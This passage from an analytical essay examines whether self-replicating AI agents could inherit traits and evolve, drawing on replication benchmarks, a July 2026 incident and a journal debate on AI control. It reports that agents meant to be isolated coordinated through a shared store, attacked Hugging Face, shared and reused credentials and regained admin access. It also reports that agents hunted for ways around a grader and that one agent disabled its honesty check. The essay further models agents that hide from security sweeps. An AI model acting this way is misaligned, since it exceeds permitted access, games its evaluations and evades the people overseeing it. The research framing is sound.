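These tests use simplified tasks and, where possible, simulated banks and cloud providers. They measure each ability separately. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. A copy that inherited the weights and a funded account would need to complete only the other two, which it would do 36% of the time. The Institute thought models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. Its scores may understate what some of them could do, because models sometimes refused a task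 or stopped early.

RepliBench doesn't test what a second generation would receive from the first. Palisade's experiments followed copies of copies, but the researchers supplied the machines, so a lack of money never limited the copying.

### What agents left on a shared message board

A security incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of what agents do with things that other agents leave behind. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

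METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. The counts are approximate, partly because METR used AI agents to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents made mistakes.

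About 37,000 of the messages shared information or ideas, and another 19,000 asked questions or made requests. The agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, but 23% of the compressed archives that METR identified were corrupted or incomplete. Posting a file in pieces on a crowded board evidently preserves it less reliably than copying a folder and verifying the copy.

The clearest handover came about ten hours after the board began. A new agent introduced itself to the agent that had started the board, said it had the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for the older agent's notes. The older agent sent a file of findings. After reading it, the new agent decided not to repeat an inspection the older agent had already done.

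The older agent also mistakenly told the newcomer that an automated grader would check how agents had obtained their answers. OpenAI used no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around it.

Agents also shared access. OpenAI reports that one agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, though METR's account mentions only two working ones. Another agent later took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. That agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, while about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different model. A credential, unlike an adapter, can therefore be useful to an agent on almost any model.

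### How much of this was inheritance

OpenAI started all the agents, and none of them is known to have copied itself, so the incident can't show whether anything on the board led to more descendants. Most of the exchange was also horizontal, between agents running at the same time. Even the handover of notes wasn't quite like inheritance from a parent, because the older agent kept running and later picked up a technique that others had posted.

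Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, but later agents used some of what they had left behind. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its system of digital signatures, which let agents prove who had written a message. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access.

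This is close to ecological inheritance, since the later agents benefited from surroundings that earlier agents had altered. But the later agents weren't descendants of the earlier ones and didn't run on the same model. A resource that rivals can also find would give one lineage an advantage only if its members were more likely to find it or better able to use it.

Similar behaviour wasn't always inherited or copied. An agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently invented the same thing independently. The first clear case of copying that METR found came later, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and decided to follow the new convention. Agents running the same model and facing similar problems can easily reach the same solution, so a shared habit is weak evidence that one got it from another.

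### Credit divides, but a password copies

Suppose the shop agent has 64 units of cloud credit and the password to a private database. In each generation, every agent makes one copy, gives it half the credit and tells it the password.

| Time | Agents | Credit per agent | Agents with a working password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| After 1 generation | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| After 3 generations | 8 | 8 | 8 |
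| After 6 generations | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| After the database's owner cancels the password | 64 | 1 | 0 |

Each agent's share of the credit shrinks as the agents copy themselves, even if none of them spends any. If each agent pays one unit per generation for its server before copying itself, the lineage spends 63 units in six generations. The 64 agents then share the one remaining unit, so none of them can pay for its server in the next generation.

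All 64 agents can use the same password, but they can also all lose access at the same time. Something like this happened on 13 July, when agents that were still running found that their Hugging Face credentials no longer worked. One posted a notice on the board that a token was invalid. A week later, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

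Copies of an agent can all have the password to the same bank account, but they must share the money in it. Ten copies can also run on the same server, but each gets less computing power than it would alone.

Cancelling a shared password also affects all 64 agents equally, so it creates no difference between them for selection to act on. If each agent had its own account, the owner or provider might close some accounts and leave others open, and the agents that kept theirs could go on copying themselves.

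### When money imitates a useful trait

Suppose two lines of agents have identical weights, prompts and code, but one starts with 64 units of credit and the other with four. If we ignore running costs, an agent copies itself whenever it has enough credit to leave itself and the copy at least one unit each.

Both lines double for two generations. The poorer line then has four agents with one unit each and stops growing. The richer line doubles four more times and reaches 64 agents. Its share of the population rises from 50% to 94%.

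For those last four doublings, the lines meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ in wealth, wealth affects how many copies they make, and copies of richer agents start out richer. But selection on wealth can't improve the agents, and the differences disappear once every agent is down to one unit.

Anything else the richer line passes on would spread along with its money. If its memory file contained a useless instruction to sign every email with a poem, 94% of agents would end up with that instruction. Someone who counted only files and descendants might wrongly conclude that the instruction helps agents reproduce.

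Inherited money can also hide the benefit of a helpful trait. In the earlier example, agents with the note about finding customers left 1.9 copies on average, and agents without it left 1.3. Suppose half the agents have the note, but those without it have inherited enough money for each to make one extra copy per generation for five generations. They then average 2.3 copies, and the share of agents with the note falls from 50% to 28%. Once the money runs out, the note spreads again, and agents with it are back in the majority three generations later. Stopping an experiment after five generations would make the note look harmful.

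Researchers could separate these effects by giving every line the same starting resources, or by swapping resources between lines. Whether success stays with the files or moves with the money after a swap would suggest which one explains it.

The Hugging Face incident shows why such a control would be necessary. The newcomer that received the notes sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Its notes may have helped, but so may its large budget, which OpenAI had set. Other agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that could end their own runs, partly because they had less to lose. An observer who didn't know the budgets might have mistaken this for a difference in character.

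### Whether the next generation can rebuild it

An inherited resource can support lasting adaptation only if it persists or descendants keep replacing it. A beaver family benefits from a dam for many generations because the young beavers also repair it. Similarly, the shop agent's descendants have to keep earning money. An agent that starts with one unit and pays one for its server has to earn two each generation to leave one for itself and one for its copy. If a skill in its files lets it do this, selection can preserve that skill, while the inherited money mainly gives each copy time to use it.

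On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased its agents' earlier message board. By 8 July, agents had built new ones. OpenAI notes that it had trained the agents' model while an earlier board existed. That training might have left the model with a tendency to look for one, stored in its weights.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. The agents may have looked for help because many of their tasks were impossible, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. To find out whether the earlier board mattered, someone would have to train the same model without access to any board, then give it the same tasks and see whether it built one as often.

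## Which changes are inherited well enough for selection to act on

For selection to spread a change, copies have to inherit it, and it has to help them leave more copies. The ten cases provide good evidence that copies can inherit changes, but very little evidence on whether those changes lead to more copies. In the table, sizes for a full set of weights are for the shop agent's model, and "No measurement" marks anything the experiments in that row didn't measure.

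| What copies inherit | Size | Copy fidelity | Source of variation | Measured effect on behaviour | Durability | Cost | Related model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights (Fudan, Palisade) | 54 GB | Can be exact | Compression, if any | No measurement | A chain of three copies | About 54 minutes per copy in that chain | No, the file is the model |
| Text genome (Hintze) | 1,791 characters | 43 of 60 exact | Sampling errors | Perfect score in a simple game | 74 of 100 lines unchanged after 300 generations | Training a tiny model for each copy | No |
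| Identity, memory and skill files (OpenClaw, Voyager) | About 50 KB | Can be exact, but agents may not read everything | The agent's own edits | From 9 to 261 words per post | No measurement | 0.04 seconds to send, plus a server and a rented model | No, but the effect varies |
| Prompts and agent code (Promptbreeder, ADAS, Darwin Gödel Machine) | A few KB for a prompt | Can be exact | A model's edits | From 20% to 50% of programming tasks solved | Gains built up over a run of 80 new agents | $275 per new agent | No, but gains ranged from 1 to 40 points |
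| Fine-tuned weights (Irregular) | 54 GB | Can be exact | Training | A lost refusal, with no rate reported | No measurement | About 430 GB of GPU memory to train all weights | No, the file is the model |
| Adapter | 16 KB to 211 MB | Can be exact | Training | Up to 10.4% misaligned answers at rank 1 | Easier to remove than changes to all the weights | 3 minutes to send 211 MB | Yes, the same base |
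| A trained trait after more training (Sleeper Agents) | Part of the weights | Depends on the new training | The new training | A fixed reply to a trigger | Anything from kept to gone after one round | Nothing extra | Stays with its own weights |
| Merged weights (Sakana AI) | 54 GB | A blend of the parents | The parents' differences and the recipe | 52% on Japanese maths, against 30% for the best parent | No measurement | About a day on four GPUs for one search | Usually the same base |
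| Traits in training data (subliminal learning) | Often 10,000 texts or more | A quarter to a half of the teacher's gain in two tests | The teacher's traits | Teacher's favourite named over 60% of the time, against 12% | No measurement | No measurement | Usually |
| Money and credentials (RepliBench, Hugging Face) | A few bytes for a password | Passwords exact, money divided | Earning, spending, losing access | No measurement | Shared credentials failed within days | The money itself | No |

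"Can be exact" means that ordinary file copying can produce an exact copy, but the Fudan and Palisade researchers checked only that a copy answered. The effects on behaviour come from very different tests, so we can't use them to tell which channel is the most powerful.

The durability column has the least evidence. Only Hintze followed inherited content for hundreds of generations, and his models were thousands of times smaller than the shop agent's. There are no durability measurements for memory files, which are probably the easiest part of an agent to change and pass on.

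### Heritability and the response to selection

Animal breeders predict a herd's response to selection, which is how far it will change in one generation, by multiplying heritability by the selection differential. The selection differential is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average. Heritability is the share of that difference that reappears in the offspring.

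Suppose shop agents send 20 sales emails a day on average, and those that get copied send an average of 30. The selection differential is the difference, 10. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation's average rises by 0.4 × 10, to 24. If the parents had sent more emails only by chance, heritability would be zero and the average would stay at 20.

Heritability can be low even when copying is perfect, because agents with identical files can still differ by chance. It rises once some agents have a note that others lack, so it depends on the population as well as the channel. None of the ten cases provides a heritability figure that would apply to an uncontrolled lineage.

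The equation also leaves out changes caused by the copying process itself. A model that keeps rewriting a prompt might make it longer every time, even if longer prompts have no advantage. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a control for this. In its experiments, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, and Claude wrote each new prompt by varying an ancestor's. Under one set of rules, every answer earned 100 units of money and every mistake cost 500, so only agents that were right more than 80% of the time made money by answering. In the control, the software replaced two randomly chosen agents each round, regardless of how much money they had. If prompts change in the same way in the control as in the runs with selection, selection isn't the cause.

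### A test for a single change

There is a simpler test for changes that an agent either has or lacks, such as a note about customers. Let *w* be the change's relative fitness, the average number of copies left by agents with the change divided by the average for agents without it, and let *r* be its retention. While the change is rare, its share of the population is multiplied by about *w* × *r* each generation, so it spreads only if *w* × *r* is greater than 1.

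| *w* | *r* | *w* × *r* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | Spreads, and its odds double in about 14 generations |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Fades |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | Spreads, then settles at 40% |

The change in the middle row helps its carriers much more than the one in the top row does, but it disappears because too few copies keep it. If one agent in 100 had it at the start, about one in 2,700 would have it ten generations later.

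The change in the bottom row stops at 40% because copies that lose it go back to being ordinary agents. If *p* is the share of agents with the change, the share in the next generation is

*p′* = *pwr* / (1 + *p*(*w* − 1))

Suppose 40 of 100 agents have the change, and ordinary agents leave one copy each. The 40 leave 48 copies, of which 43.2 on average keep the change. The other 60 leave 60 copies, so the share with the change is 43.2 out of 108, which is still 40%. If the copies that lost the change broke down instead of reverting, the change would keep spreading until nearly every agent had it.

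A copy that breaks down therefore has a different effect from one that reverts. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could no longer edit code. In a lineage of such agents, this would lower *w*, because the broken copies would leave no descendants. A copy that only overlooks a note when rewriting its memory lowers *r* instead.

The test assumes a large population in which *w* and *r* stay constant and the change spreads only from parent to copy. It leaves out chance, which matters most when a change is new. In a standard model of random copying in a population of constant size, a change with *w* × *r* = 1.08 that starts in a single agent dies out about six times in seven. The test is also too strict when there is horizontal transmission. The change with *w* × *r* = 0.72 could spread if each carrier also passed it to an average of 0.3 unrelated agents per generation.

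To spread, a change needs a *w* above 1/*r*. For a file that every agent copies whole, *w* only has to be slightly more than 1. In the invented example of agents that rewrite their memory, *r* was 0.76, so a note would need a *w* above 1.32. If each generation trained its model from scratch on its parent's outputs and only a quarter of students picked up a trait, the trait would need a *w* above 4. A quarter is only a rough stand-in for *r*, because the subliminal-learning experiments measured how strongly a student shows a trait rather than how many students have it.

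### Large effects on behaviour, unknown effects on copying

A change can greatly alter an agent's behaviour without affecting *w*. OpenClaw's Contrarian agent disagreed with others about three times as often as the control, but nobody knows whether an argumentative agent would earn more money or get more servers. A tiny change can also have a large effect. In Hintze's population, deleting two line breaks accounts for a rise in exact copies from about 5.5% to 92%.

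No one measured fitness in an uncontrolled setting in any of the ten cases. Palisade counted working copies, but on machines that its researchers had supplied. Hintze's models competed to reproduce, but his software set the computing budget and ran every child. In the test, *r* is therefore much easier to estimate than *w*. A researcher could copy an agent 100 times and check how many copies still follow a note, but estimating *w* would require releasing the agents or building a realistic substitute for the outside world.

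### How inherited learning changes the speed

In the retention test, an agent either has a change or lacks it. Agents that learn can also improve gradually and pass on their progress. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much faster this makes a population adapt.

Applied to the shop agents, their model works like this. Each agent rents a server from company A or company B. In every generation, one company closes all the agents' accounts, and the agents at the other leave *m* copies each. Company A stays open with probability *p*, and each agent in a lineage chooses A with probability *f*. The lineage's average growth, measured in logarithms, is

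*p* log(*mf*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *f*))

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. If A stays open 60% of the time, 60% of the agents should choose it. A lineage that always chose A would grow faster for a while, then lose every member at once.

Now *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already chooses A 60% of the time, and the others still choose it 40% of the time, which costs them about 8% of their growth per generation. Lo and Zhao simulated how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of this loss:

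| Kind of evolution | What the other agents do | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Never change, so the better lineage has to replace them | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Try a variant that closes up to half of the gap, then learn | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | Try ten variants, keep the best, then learn | 3.9 |

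Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better behaviour starts out rare, which doesn't delay learning. If the behaviour had started 100 times rarer, selection would need roughly 57 more generations. If no agent had it at the start, selection could never produce it, because the model leaves out mutation.

The 10% is the share of the gap an agent closes by learning, multiplied by the share of that progress its copies inherit. Learning beats selection in the long run only if this product exceeds 7.8%. If agents closed 20% of the gap but passed on only a third of that progress, the product would be 6.7%, below the threshold. Learning alone would still eliminate 99% of the loss sooner than selection, in about 34 generations, because selection starts so slowly.

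The most important assumption is that learning always moves agents towards the behaviour that is best for reproduction. The agent-directed version also assumes that an outside evaluator identifies the best variant without error. Lo and Zhao show that if the target is wrong, agents approach the wrong behaviour at the same speed, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Natural selection still favours the rare agents with the right behaviour, but correcting the mistake can take very long. If agents learned to choose A 55% of the time instead of the correct 60%, the lineage with the right behaviour would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one agent in 10,000 to half the population.

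The shop agent would probably learn from its sales. If higher sales pay for more copies, its lineage might adapt almost as fast as in the favourable case. If they don't, the agent could get better at running the shop without getting better at reproducing.

### Whether AI is bred or feral

In April 2026, an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry began a debate in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people control copying and decide what counts as success, while in their ecosystem scenario, an open environment drives selection and human control weakens.

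The most worrying argument in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that imperfect control of reproduction selects for ways around the controls, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The article recommends "absolute and complete" human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

The retention test supports much of this. Suppose a security sweep shuts down 90% of ordinary agents before they can copy themselves, but only 50% of agents that hide. Agents that hide are then five times as likely to survive (*w* = 5), so hiding becomes more common even if only a quarter of copies inherit it. But the lineage that hides can still die out. If each surviving agent makes three copies, agents that hide average 1.5 copies each, counting those that are shut down. With a retention of 0.25, only 0.375 of those copies also hide.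 With a retention of 0.9, 1.35 do, and the lineage grows. Imperfect control can therefore be enough, but it has to be stronger when copies inherit the means of escape more reliably.

In his reply, a PNAS letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought that Müller and his co-authors had overstated how close it was. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* sets out his case at length. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the April article presents as a step towards an ecosystem, people chose the programming tests that decided which agents had offspring. Users are still breeders when many of them select models for different purposes, just as thousands of farmers and dog owners were. Even people who select AI for crime are breeding it for their own ends. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would need either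 deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The table supports his description of the present, since researchers had written the rules wherever selection took place. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats today's models as an evolving population, but it uses benchmark performance as fitness and counts fine-tuning and distillation as reproduction. Under that definition, a model can have many offspring without copying itself.

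However, breeders sometimes also get traits they didn't select for. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent earned a perfect score by disabling the check on its honesty, and some of Hintze's populations evolved to stop mutating although he wanted them to adapt. Boudry's estimate of thousands of generations fits blind mutation better than it fits agents that edit and test themselves. In Lo and Zhao's model, such agents adapt in a few generations if they have the right feedback.

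The two sides also disagree about whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Müller and his co-authors argue that breeding cows for milk doesn't help them escape, while selecting AI for cognitive ability narrows the gap that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But unlike chess programs, which can only choose moves, the systems in Palisade's tests could operate computers. Their success at installing a copy rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, though Anthropic presumably didn't select them for copying. This supports the claim that the ability to replicate comes with general skill, but it doesn't show that a wish to replicate does too.

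The idea of domestication also has a gap, because the breeder need not be human. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. If the shop agent tested its own edits and copied only the best version, it would be breeding its descendants, but people would have no more control over them than over a feral population. Boudry and Friederich do accept that reproduction without human supervision is dangerous. *The Selfish Machine*, their earlier paper, says that superintelligent AIs competing this way could be a grave threat.

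### The reply and the call for thresholds

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2 July 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can fail, because breeders have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. This is probably its best answer to Boudry. A test of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. The models trained on insecure code were also hard to assess from their ordinary answers, since some misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data.

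The reply is less convincing about how near the danger is. It says that AI systems have already replicated "without explicit prompting" and made unauthorised copies of themselves, citing the Fudan and Palisade studies. But in both studies' main experiments, researchers told the agents to replicate, and Palisade's researchers also chose the machines to attack. According to The Brighter Side of News, the more cautious April article said that known agents weren't capable of full self-replication.

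Müller and his co-authors add that nobody should wait for certainty when the worst outcome could be the collapse of society. This argument supports precautions even if Boudry is right about the timing. He largely accepts it and supports their proposed safeguards. He thinks self-replicating AI will probably escape eventually, but he expects a long contest with defenders, as with computer viruses, rather than the end of the world.

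On 10 July, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked how a regulator could tell when breeding was turning into an ecosystem. They propose checking a system for five properties:

1. It can create new instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist and pass to later instances.
3. It can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
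4. Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, sales or survival.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

They argue that a regulator should assess the whole system, because a harmless model can become part of a lineage once it has storage, tools and a way to copy itself. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a single run. They would also require developers to keep lineage records and to meet conditions before release, including a ban on unsupervised self-deployment, the ability to revoke variants, and shutdown tests planned in advance.

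None of the properties or conditions measures how reliably copies inherit a change. An OpenClaw agent with a cloud account might have all five properties whether its copies retained 95% of useful changes or 5%. Hintze sets further requirements for a way of reproducing to count as evolvable. Selection must improve the replicators, they must be able to keep adapting without losing their ability to replicate, and copying a capable model must not take too many resources. A regulator could add a measured retention rate for each channel, which a laboratory can estimate without releasing anything.

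Lineage records would help with this by showing which agent descended from which. Rana and Singh's proposed list covers prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings, but it doesn't mention training data, so a trait that entered through another model's outputs could spread to every later copy without the records showing its source.
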